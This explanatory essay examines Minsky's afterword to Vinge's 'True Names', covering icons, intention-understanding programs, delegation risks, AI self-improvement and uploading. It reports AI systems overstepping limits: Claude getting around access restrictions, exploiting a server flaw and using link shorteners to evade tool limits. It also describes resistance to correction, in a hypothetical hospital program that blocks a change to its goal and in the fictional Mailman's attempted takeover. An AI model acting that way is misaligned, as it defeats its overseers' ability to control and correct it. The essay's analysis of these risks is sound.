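# Marvin Minsky's afterword to Vernor Vinge's "True Names"

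## What is the afterword, and what story does it comment on?

Marvin Minsky's afterword to "True Names" is an essay about how people use things they do not understand, including their own minds. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote it for a reissue of Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a science fiction novella whose characters use a worldwide computer network as though it were a land of magic. Bluejay Books published the reissue in November 1984.

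Minsky thinks the novella is mainly about "how we cope with things we don't understand". His first example is driving. A driver steers a car without knowing how its engine works, a passenger trusts the driver without knowing how that driver works, and strangest of all, the driver does not know how he himself works. Minsky argues that we cope by using analogies. When something is too strange or complicated to deal with directly, people pick out the parts of its behaviour they can follow and give them the name or symbol of something familiar. Vinge's characters do this with computers, and Minsky thinks everybody does it with their own brain, so he calls the fantasy "a realistic portrait of our own, real-life predicament".

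### The two men in 1984

Minsky was 57 when he wrote the afterword and had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1958. IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* credits him and John McCarthy with establishing the basic concepts of artificial intelligence. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1969. The afterword openly borrows from "The Society of Mind", a book he was then preparing, which explains a mind as the work of many simpler, specialised parts, none of which is itself a mind.

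Bluejay's note on the authors describes Minsky as the director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which was at least ten years out of date in 1984. The IEEE Computer Society dates his directorship to 1970–1972, while The Franklin Institute's *Marvin Minsky* says he founded the laboratory in 1959 and co-directed it until 1974. Patrick Winston ran the laboratory from 1972 to 1997, according to his MIT News obituary. In 1984 Minsky was Donner Professor of Science.

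Vernor Vinge was 40, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and had been publishing stories since 1965. He had two earlier novels behind him, but it was "True Names" that made his reputation, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. (Many readers now know him better for the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.)

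The novella grew out of a chat between Vinge and a stranger, which Janet Abbate retells in *True Risks?* from Vinge's own account. The two were logged into the same computer under invented names, and each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge gave up first and signed off by claiming to be a personality simulator whose artificial nature would show if they kept talking. He realised afterwards that he had just lived through a science fiction story.

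### The story

"True Names" takes place in a near-future United States where computers do much of the government's work and nearly every job involves a terminal. Skilled users connect to the network through a "Portal", five electrodes attached to the scalp, and enter the Other Plane, a shared simulated world of swamps, castles and monsters. The scenery helps them navigate the network. For example, a safe route from one computer system to the next looks like a row of stones across a swamp. The traveller's subconscious knows what the stones stand for and handles the connections, while the conscious mind only has to choose where to step.

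Vinge explains the engineering with some care. A Portal carries about fifty thousand baud, a measure of signalling speed, which is far less than video needs. The equipment must therefore send cues rather than pictures of the swamp, and the user's imagination supplies the damp boots and the cold air, much as a reader builds a scene from a few dozen words. The characters also argue about why magic should suit a computer network. Some hold that spells and castles are easier to think with than files and protocols. The hero agrees, but suspects the real reason is that magic is fun.

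The hero is Roger Pollack, a novelist in northern California who belongs to a club of expert hackers called the Coven. The members call themselves warlocks and hide their legal identities, the "true names" of the title, because anyone who learns one can blackmail its owner or hand him to the police. In the first scene, federal agents who have learned Pollack's true name come to his house. They threaten to jail him or take away his licence to use computers unless he helps them find the Mailman, a mysterious figure on the Other Plane who seems to be rewriting the programs the government uses to allocate resources and interpret its laws. About thirty percent of the programs the agents can check directly show tampering.

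The Mailman never talks in real time. It communicates through an old-fashioned teleprinter and may take an hour or a week to reply. Erythrina, one of the strongest warlocks, at first thinks the delay means the Mailman is far away, and suspects an alien invader in the asteroid belt. She and Pollack use the computing power of the government and much of the rest of the world to destroy the Mailman in a long battle.

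Erythrina explains what they were fighting only afterwards. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. It wrote a kernel, a small core program meant to run inside large systems and grow in power and awareness without supervision. The managers cancelled the project, but she guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy running. Ordinary programs handled the tasks the Mailman did quickly. The part that held conversations was self-aware, but it needed hours of computing to produce seconds of awareness, and in several years it had only fifteen or twenty hours of anything like human consciousness.

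In the afterword, Minsky cites the Mailman as a machine with motives of its own. This fits poorly with the novella, in which Erythrina says that it was "only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to guard the system against everyone, including its owners.

Erythrina turns out to be Debbie Charteris, a frail old woman in Providence, Rhode Island, who once designed military software. She has had one stroke and expects another. Before leaving the battlefield, she worked out how to adapt the Mailman's kernel so it would accept any personality, and each time she enters the network she transfers a little more of her own. She tells Pollack that when her body dies, she will still exist and he can still talk to her. She will be slow, like the Mailman, until she designs faster processors.

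### What Minsky takes from the magic

Minsky uses the example of a door to explain icons. If an architect invented a way of getting from one place to another that looked and worked like nothing anyone had seen, visitors would not know what it was for. But if it had a rectangular outline, a waist-high knob or a sign reading "EXIT", they would use it correctly without thinking. The decoration would misrepresent the mechanism, but for Minsky an icon is meant to show how a thing can be used, not how it works.

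An icon therefore has to fit the user more than the object, because the idea of a use is in the user's mind. Minsky applies this to a comic scene in which Virginia, the agent in charge of Pollack, catches up with him on the Other Plane as a bullfrog on a lily pad. Pollack sees a frog because "frog" is a symbol his mind already has. The same principle had just reached commercial products. Minsky traces it from early computer games through Alan Kay's research group at Xerox in the 1970s to Apple's Macintosh. He adds that attempts to draw icons of how programs work had been less successful, perhaps because they force people too far into low-level detail.

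Minsky's argument is most convincing when the door works. If the door jams, a knob and a sign don't help, and somebody has to know about the mechanism. Minsky partly concedes this later in the essay, when he observes that people start to form theories about walking only after they have injured a leg.

### Editions, and how the essay came about

Vinge dated the novella June 1979 to January 1980. At 30,000 words, it was too long for most anthologies and awkward to sell. Dell published it in 1981 with George R. R. Martin's "Nightflyers" in a double volume, Binary Star #5. SFcrowsnest's *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier by Vernor Vinge* reports from Vinge's later introduction that the novella was the first story he wrote on a word processor.

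James Frenkel connects the main editions. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frenkel, James R*, he was the uncredited editor of the Binary Star series, founded Bluejay Books in 1983, and edited "True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier", an anthology that Tor published in 2001. Bluejay published the novella as a separate book with nineteen full-page drawings by Bob Walters. The front cover advertised Minsky's afterword, according to Author Wars' *True Names*, a catalogue record. Bluejay ceased trading in 1986. The New York Times reported that by August 2001 the novella had been out of print and hard to find for years, in an article that quoted Minsky's sentence about coping with things we don't understand. The Tor anthology made the novella and the afterword available again. It changed only the typography of the afterword, according to the Author Wars record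 for that book, and dropped the drawings. Publishers Weekly thought that Minsky and the computer designer Danny Hillis showed the deepest understanding of Vinge's vision among the contributors.

Abbate writes that Minsky made "True Names" the subject of his keynote speech at a science fiction awards banquet, shortly after the novella appeared, and was then invited to write the afterword. She gives no source for this story and does not name the banquet or the person who invited him. Frenkel, as head of Bluejay, is the most likely person to have done so.

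The essay was almost certainly finished after 1983, although Abbate and Kirkus Reviews also date it to that year. Its copyright date is 1984, and Minsky writes that the Macintosh, which Apple launched in January 1984, had already brought icons into the mainstream. All of the evidence would fit if Minsky was invited to write the essay in 1983 and wrote it in 1984.

### Two versions of the text

A shorter variant, dated October 1, 1984, about a month before the Bluejay printing, survives on an MIT server under the heading Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). It covers roughly the first third of the printed essay and stops at the Mailman. It omits the whole discussion of consciousness and the question of whether Erythrina could live on inside the network. Judging by the heading, the likely reason is that Minsky was adapting the essay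 for "The Society of Mind" and didn't need to repeat the parts that summarise that book.

Some changes within the shared portion affect the sense:

| | Bluejay edition | MIT file |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | What "True Names" is about | How people in general cope with what they don't understand |
| End of programming as we know it | "We will not much longer" write large systems by hand | We will "eventually" stop doing so |
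| First risk | Deceiving ourselves about what we want | Leaving the choice of means to a servant |
| Second risk | Leaving the choice of means to a servant | Deceiving ourselves about what we want |
| Last risk | Machines that make themselves more powerful | The same |

The difference in the second row matters for judging Minsky as a forecaster, because he commits to a nearer date in the printed version.

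The MIT file is clearly a working document. Two passages, one on the door and one on the brain's ignorance of its own location, appear twice in a row in different wordings. Each time, the first version is a looser variant and the second is close to the Bluejay text. The file's last sentence also contains an error left over from editing. Even so, MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography* lists the afterword and quotes a sentence from it in the file's wording rather than the book's.

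### The order of the argument

The Bluejay text has no headings, and Minsky moves between Vinge's plot and his own theories without much warning. Its steps run as follows.

1. People handle what they don't understand by giving it familiar names and symbols, as with the disguised door.
2. Icons express uses. Computer designers had already learned this from games.
3. Programming will therefore change. People will state what they want, and "intention-understanding programs" will write the code.
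4. This brings the risks set out in the table, of which the gravest is a machine that improves itself and puts its goals ahead of ours. The MIT file ends here.
5. Minsky turns to Erythrina and asks whether her copy would be a genuine extension of her. To answer, he says, we first have to ask what a self is.
6. A self steers by symbols too. To turn while walking, a person first tips towards the inside of the turn and then catches the fall with the next step, using hundreds of muscles, bones and joints. The conscious mind contributes little more than "go that way". Consciousness, on this view, is the part of the mind that specialises in using the other parts, and it knows very little about how they work.
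7. Looking inward more carefully would not help. The raw signals of the brain would mean nothing to the parts of us that deal in plans and goals.
8. The reason lies in how the mind is built. Minsky suspects that the skull holds perhaps a hundred different kinds of computer, each with its own way of representing things, and that these can do little more than trigger one another through symbols.
9. Life as a simulation could therefore be very much like ordinary life, since we are already processes running inside machines. Minsky answers two objections, that we do not feel like machines and that nobody could build a machine on the scale of a brain. What is missing, he concludes, is most of the knowledge needed to make such machines intelligent. On whether anyone will ever supply it, his advice is never to say "never".

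## What did Minsky predict about programs that carry out our wishes, and what did he fear?

Minsky predicted that instead of writing large programs step by step, people would tell a computer what they wanted and a program would write the code. He feared that we don't really know what we want, and that a program free to choose its own methods can misread our wishes. He also feared that we will be tempted to build machines that increase their own power and put their goals ahead of ours.

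### From the door to the program

Minsky bases his forecast on the example of the disguised door. Visitors can use the door because the knob and the sign show only its use. He thinks all names and symbols work like this. We can describe anything at many levels of detail, and a symbol keeps only the details that serve our present purpose, so he calls symbols "only partial truths". Which details we can drop depends on what we are trying to do. For example, a locksmith has to consider the hinges that a visitor can ignore.

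Most programming in 1984 meant spelling out every step. To list the customers who owed money, a programmer typically wrote instructions to open a file, read each record, compare two numbers, keep or discard the record, and stop at the end. Minsky complains that programming languages can describe only processes, while the people who use programs care about results.

Minsky expected people to express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, as freely as they do in everyday life. "Intention-understanding programs" would then write the code. People would build what they knew about low-level programming into these programs "once and for all", so users could forget about it and state what they wanted without seeing how the programs did it.

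Minsky saw signs of the same view in the novella, and Erythrina's career supports it. In the story's 1990s, she worked on missile defence software, which the Defense Department was trying to write in procedural languages. She says that would have taken "a thousand years and a couple of wars", and she moved the team to programming through the Portal instead.

Minsky admits that somebody would first have to invent good ways to express intentions, and that this may be much harder than it sounds. The three risks he describes start with this difficulty.

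### The three risks

People struggling with a program or an essay often tell themselves that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Minsky thinks they are deceiving themselves. Their excuse assumes that the mind has a central self with pure, unmixed wishes, and that the only difficulty is communicating them. He calls this picture "pre-Freudian", since on his own theory a mind has many parts that want different things. If he is right, better ways of talking to computers can't fully solve the problem, because people don't have fully formed wishes to communicate.

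This seems too pessimistic for many ordinary requests. People often find out what they want by looking at a draft and objecting to it. A client who can't describe the house she wants can still tell the architect that the kitchen is too dark. A program that shows its work and accepts corrections would be much less dangerous, at least where somebody can inspect the result and undo it.

Delegation becomes risky when we let a servant choose how to do the job. The more methods the servant may use, the more likely it is to pick one that we would have ruled out if we had thought of it, and we may notice too late to turn back. Minsky cites three old tales. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Faust makes a bargain with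 the devil. Minsky groups these tales together, but they describe different faults. The broom does exactly what the boy told it to do, so clearer instructions would have saved him. They wouldn't have helped Faust, because the devil understands him perfectly well and has plans of his own.

Minsky's "ultimate risk" is that we will design programs to make themselves more and more powerful by learning and "self-evolution". He thinks we will be tempted to do this partly for the power and partly out of laziness, because working out our own desires is hard. He suggests that if a genie offered you three wishes, your first would be for it to tell you what you want most. He warns that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for machines this powerful to put their goals ahead of ours.

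A single wish can run into all three risks. Suppose a hospital director tells a program that understands intentions to cut the waiting time for operations. She wants patients treated sooner, a better figure in the annual report, and surgeons who don't resign from overwork, but she thinks of these as one clear wish and has never had to rank them. Left to choose its methods, the program lowers the average in the quickest way it can find, which is to book small operations first and remove anyone who misses a phone call from the list, so the sickest patients wait longer.

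The director, tired of rewriting her instructions, then lets the program improve itself and decide what the hospital needs. Its designers gave it the goal of shortening the average waiting time but forgot to make it accept corrections. When she finds out about the missing patients and tries to change the goal, the program predicts that the change would lengthen the average wait and blocks it, even though nobody gave it the goal of running the hospital.

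### Did the Mailman have motives of its own?

Minsky illustrates the ultimate risk with four machines from fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" protect people from themselves. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* protects them from an unsuspected enemy. HAL, in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, considers the crew inadequate to the mission. All three pursue, in their own way, a purpose that somebody gave them. Only the Mailman, in Minsky's account, acts "simply because the new machine has motives of its very own".

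Erythrina's explanation, that the kernel was only doing its job, suggests the opposite. The designers wanted it to develop regardless of the policies or mistakes of the people operating the system, and she suspects it would eventually have used nuclear blackmail to bring the rest of the world into line. This is a case of delegation, because the designers gave the kernel a broad purpose and left it to decide what counted as a threat.

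Her account is open to question. She pieced it together from the Mailman's remains, and she had just adapted the same kernel for her own use, so she had a reason to make it sound like a faithful tool. But nobody in the novella offers a better explanation, and Minsky gives no evidence for his. His link between the Mailman and self-improvement is better supported, since the Mailman's growth turned a badly specified instruction into an attempt to take over the government.

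The difference matters for preventing such a thing. Careful instructions will not help much if machines simply acquire ambitions. But if the Mailman was doing its job, the fault lay in a design that made it treat its owners' decisions as one more source of trouble, and a careful reviewer could have found that fault by reading the design.

### What Wiener and Good had already said

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had made much of the argument about delegation 24 years earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He cited "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw" to make the same point, that magic in these tales grants wishes literally. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised checking, before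 starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its goal is the one "which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it.

Wiener also explained why the owner might fail to step in, which Minsky does not. A machine can act faster than people can find out what it is doing, so its owner may not know when to switch it off. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He did not think cleverness would make a machine safer. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence does not go with complete obedience.

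The idea of self-improving machines was also older than Minsky's afterword. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. His remedy was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He developed the argument in a later paper, in a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they could. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good remarked that hardly anybody outside science fiction made this point.

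Minsky's main addition is the risk of self-deception. Wiener assumes that we have a purpose "which we really desire" and that the difficulty is getting it into the machine intact. Minsky doubts that we have such a purpose. He also uses his genie to explain why people might willingly hand over control by asking a machine to decide what they should want. His choice of "With Folded Hands" is a good answer to Good's 1959 remedy, because the trouble with Williamson's robots comes from their aim of serving human beings.

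Minsky's argument is weakest on the ultimate risk. He asserts that a slight error would be enough but never explains why, whereas Wiener had pointed to speed and Good to machines designing machines. One reason, which Minsky doesn't give, is that a machine will usually get further with any goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, so even a slightly wrong goal could lead it to resist correction. He doesn't propose a remedy either, and moves straight on to whether Erythrina could live inside the network.

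### Programs that write programs

The forecast about programming has largely come true. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had told them to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, with the help of AI. They came close to doing so in ten months. The company grew to depend on AI for checking the code as well as for writing it:

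| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by the company as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Minsky looked forward to the day when nobody would be "burdened with the need to understand all the smaller details", but he also thought it risky to escape the responsibility of understanding how a program carries out our wishes. This company has gone a long way towards that day. The study by He and colleagues found no sudden damage, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. But they warn that reversals are a poor guide to slow harm, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and the company they chose was unusually well suited to AI. Human review is where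 somebody is most likely to notice that a program does what the person asked for but not what they needed. Reviewers' attention has become the scarce resource, as the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

Minsky predicted in the printed essay that the change would come before "much longer", but it took about forty years. In the MIT file he wrote "eventually", which has proved more accurate. He also expected people to break away from programming languages, but AI systems mostly write code in the same languages that people use, and plain English has turned out to be a workable way to tell them what to write.

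Minsky's biggest mistake was about where the programs would get their skill. He imagined people collecting what they knew about programming and building it in, but today's coding models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of existing code and text. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) had come closer by predicting that an ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Nobody did the job once and for all, either. Anthropic, whose coding tool the company's developers used, released three new leading models between September 2025 and February 2026.

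The mistake makes Minsky's worries more serious. If people had written the knowledge in by hand, somebody could look up how a program interprets a request, but even the engineers who built a trained network can only partly explain how it does so.

### Agents that work around restrictions

AI systems acting on their own have provided real cases of delegation going wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model, Claude, did during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged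 to US government agencies.

Anthropic reports that these actions had minimal real-world impact. It is judging its own product, although it also notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Claude's use of link shorteners illustrates Minsky's point on a small scale. The tool had limits, but Claude was free enough in its choice of means to get around them. It didn't need motives of its own to do this. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This response also fits Minsky's analysis, because it leaves Claude fewer methods to choose from.

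### AI that chooses AI experiments

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so self-improvement is no longer only a subject for fiction. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. The researchers set eight problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Humans and AI systems did better if they reached a given score with less computing time.

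Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, as a deliberately naive extrapolation, the model's median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

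This is still some way from a program that improves itself, because people chose the problems and defined success. The researchers also looked for real inventions, meaning solutions with at least one structural component that didn't exist in the published literature. They found none in 540 submissions by AI models, but they found none in the human experts' submissions either, which weakens the result as evidence against the models.

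One of their side experiments bears on Minsky's genie, because the models had to decide for themselves what an unclear wish meant. On four of the problems, the researchers hid the scoring rule and gave only a general description of the task. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half, from 1.12 times the human level to 0.54. Four problems are too few for a statistically significant result, and no human tried the version with the hidden rule, so people's efficiency might have fallen as much. In almost every run, the models made up their own tests of success, and Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data that matched its guess about what the researchers wanted.

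Choosing which ideas are worth pursuing may be harder for AI than choosing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas later published. The agents fell well short. They were better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning them into the concrete methods researchers went on to use. However, the comparison treats the human choices as the standard, so an agent with better ideas than the rest of its field would also score low.

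## Could a person live on inside a computer?

Erythrina tells Pollack that the program she is building in the network is "growing into a true Erythrina, who is also truly me". In the afterword, Minsky asks whether she could be right. Her simulation might be the same person as the old woman in Providence, a genuine extension of her, or a new being that resembles her only by "some sort of structural coincidence". He says that because Erythrina is fictional, we should ask about our own selves instead. When he returns to the simulation, he answers a different question, whether life inside a computer would be like life outside one. He thinks it could be "very much the same".

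### The self at its terminal

Minsky finds it strange that people can think without knowing how they do it. We know as little about how we get ideas as about how we turn a corner on foot. Someone who has solved a hard problem can usually report only "I suddenly realized" or "It occurred to me". Our everyday words for thinking come from digestion and childbirth, as when we speak of ruminating on a plan or conceiving one. Minsky argues that if we could see inside our minds, we would have something more useful to say.

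Minsky explains this by the limited job of consciousness, which is to use the other parts of the mind. He compares consciousness to somebody at a computer terminal who picks names from a menu and never sees the processes they start. The disguised door works the same way, except that the machinery is inside the user's head. Our goals also shape what we notice, so it is hard to see a hammer as anything but a thing to hammer with.

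Some mystics claim that we could see more by sitting still and quieting our usual thoughts. Minsky replies that this would also quiet the parts of the mind that can interpret complicated things. We would learn little from the nervous system's signals anyway. Biofeedback devices turn these signals into sounds or pictures, which can help a patient learn to use an injured limb but do not give the patient a theory of walking. Scientists developed their partial theories of walking by applying three centuries of mechanics and a century of work on control systems, not by watching the signals carefully.

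### A hundred kinds of computer

Minsky thinks the mind is a society of a hundred or so kinds of computer, rather than a single machine, and that these accumulated over 400 million years of evolution. He points out that different regions of the brain deal with spoken words and with musical pitch, and that one region seems to specialise in faces. He also thinks the parts need some kind of management, or they would only compete. As in a large company, the higher levels set goals and the lower levels do the skilled work.

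These parts can't explain themselves to one another, because their languages are too small. Minsky argues that small languages are hard to translate. French and English words have too many meanings, but a translator can narrow them down until they match. Two tiny languages may have nothing to match. Suppose one part of the brain can signal only that a line tilts left or right, and another can signal only that a muscle should tighten or relax. Nothing in the second language corresponds to "tilts left", so it can't be translated. The first part can still set off the second, and Minsky thinks most communication inside the brain works this way.

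The argument works only if the two parts do different jobs. Two thermostats have very small languages, yet we can translate perfectly between them because both distinguish too hot from too cold. Even when the parts do different jobs, an outsider with a rich language can still describe both, as brain scientists do. The argument gives a good reason why looking inward fails, but no reason to think the brain is beyond understanding.

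Minsky reused much of this material in "The Society of Mind" (1986). In its *Glossary and Bibliography*, he says that he adapted the description of consciousness in section 6.1 from the "True Names" essay. That section, *Consciousness*, keeps the driver, the walker and the sorcerer's spells, and adds an account of what a signal is. Pressing a car's accelerator only signals the engine to move the car, and the designer could have made the same pedal steer. Minsky also reused his passages on getting ideas, in *Thinking Without Thinking*, and on small languages, in *Internal Communication*. He is blunter in the glossary than in the afterword, using "consciousness" mainly for the "myth" that minds perceive what happens inside themselves.

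Minsky drew on the same ideas in an after-dinner speech at the 1985 Personal Computer Forum. The blogger ^z (2024) copied out parts of a transcript in *MarvinMinskySpeaks*. In one excerpt, Minsky compares consciousness to a door between two big rooms full of hardware that we don't understand. One room is the real world and the other is the machinery in our heads.

### How well people know their own minds

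Minsky cites no experiments for his low opinion of self-knowledge, but psychologists had already published some. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a puzzle that Norman Maier set in 1931. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", much like Minsky's examples. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

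In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Minsky similarly suggests that we learn about ourselves in the ways we learn about everything else.

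Later work supports a more favorable view of self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the objection that the shoppers' ignorance of what had caused their decision is different from ignorance of the decision process. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of the process more directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine features, then reported how much each feature had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which is hard to explain if people can only guess about themselves from the outside.

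The same participants knew what they wanted from a home but were much vaguer about how they had chosen one, for example whether they had weighed all the features or used a shortcut. The standardised coefficients linking their reports to their behaviour were 0.22 to 0.27 for the method and 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights. Minsky exaggerates our ignorance, but he is roughly right about where it lies.

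Language models show a similar weakness. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. The evidence that models have special access to their own states is mixed.

### The machine dilemma

Minsky concludes that each of us already knows "what it is like to be simulated by a computer". His example is a dining table. Physically, the table is only a crowd of molecules held near one another by forces, but we see a thing to put things on. The brain adds the familiar form and purpose, so it already constructs part of our everyday world.

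The example is good evidence that a simulated world could feel real to somebody with a brain, such as Pollack when he feels the damp of the swamp through his boots. But once Erythrina's body has died, her mind will be simulated as well as her surroundings, and the table is no evidence either way about whether a simulated mind would feel anything.

Minsky imagines an opponent who protests, "I certainly don't feel like a machine!" He replies that if you aren't a machine, you can't say how it feels to be one, and that if you are, you may not know it. You can think without knowing how thinking works, he argues, just as you can drive without knowing how an engine works.

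This defeats the protest but proves nothing about what we are, because the same reasoning would protect almost any claim about our hidden nature. For example, a believer in immortal souls could tell a doubter that if he isn't a soul, he can't say how being one feels, and if he is one, he might not have noticed. Introspection can't refute either claim, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Minsky's positive case rests on his theory that simple parts can add up to a mind, which was still a proposal in 1984.

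The opponent's last objection is that nobody could build a machine as large as a brain, with its billions of cells and countless connections. Minsky replies that this objection is almost entirely outdated. A million bits of computer memory cost a million dollars in 1960 and a hundred dollars in 1984, when some computers already had billions of bits.

Minsky was right about the trend but declared the objection dead too early. In his Scientific American article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) says the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Storing one bit for each would have cost ten billion dollars at the 1984 price, and a working brain needs its synapses to act, not just to be stored. But if the price had kept falling at the same rate, the storage would have cost a million dollars after another 24 years.

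### Would the simulation understand anything?

The philosopher John Searle had already attacked the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He follows the program perfectly without understanding any Chinese. If Searle is right, Erythrina's program could produce everything she would have said without understanding any of it.

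A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, though the man is only one part of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the man might then be running a second mind that does understand it, much as one computer can run two programs that share no information. Minsky wrote one of the comments that the journal printed with Searle's article, and philosophers trace this version of the reply partly to him.

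Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add numbers. The dispute is over whether thinking is more like rain or arithmetic in this respect, and neither the Chinese room nor the dilemma settles it.

In the 1994 article, Minsky says he has no patience with philosophers who claim that machines lack some vital ingredient. He accuses them all of assuming what they set out to prove, the existence of a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. This accusation doesn't fit Searle, who thought that brains produce understanding through ordinary biology and that other physical systems might too. Searle denied only that running a program was enough by itself to produce understanding.

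### Which one is Erythrina?

Even if the simulated Erythrina has a full mental life, it could be somebody else's life. When Charteris, the old woman in Providence, explains her plan to Pollack, she and the program both exist. If each were the same person as the original Erythrina, they would also be the same person as each other. Yet Charteris could have her second stroke while the program kept running unaffected.

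Vinge gives her two links to the computer, and they suggest different answers. The first is a program that makes up for her failing attention on the Other Plane. It keeps a thirty-second backup, reloads her short-term memory when her mind wanders, and can fill in for several seconds during a serious lapse. Part of her thinking already happens outside her brain. The second is the adapted kernel, which receives a little more of her at each visit. Her brain loses nothing in the process, so the kernel is a growing copy rather than a replacement.

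Minsky's own theory makes the copying hard to believe. If the conscious mind handles only names from a menu, a recording of what passes through the Portal might capture the menu but miss the machinery behind it. The copying time depends on whether the copy must include that machinery. In his 1994 article, Minsky cites an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, which implies that a person could learn and later recall about three billion bits in a century. At one bit per signal, Vinge's Portal could carry that much in about 17 hours. Sending one bit for every synapse would take more than sixty years, and Charteris, who is already old and ill, would probably not live that long.

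Suppose the copy is nevertheless perfect. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed almost the same case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a man on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original alive. The scan has damaged his heart, and he learns that he will die within days while the replica lives on. Parfit accepted that the replica would not be the same person, but thought this mattered much less than we suppose, because what we have reason to care about is that somebody continues our memories, intentions and character. On this view, Charteris could accept that she will die and still regard her prospects as about as good as ordinary survival.

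David Chalmers put more weight on how the transfer happens, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose surgeons replace one percent of a patient's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. There seems to be no month in which she dies, so Chalmers thought it plausible that she survives the whole process. But if a computer copies her brain and leaves it running, the copy looks like a different person, and destroying the brain afterwards would not obviously change that. Chalmers left open whether people survive uploading in general, though he said he would be happy to upload himself gradually. Erythrina's kernel grows gradually, but it takes over nothing from her brain, so his argument for survival does not apply to it. His argument fits her attention program much better. If that program took over her failing abilities one by one until her brain performed none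 of them, she would have a far stronger claim to have moved into the computer.

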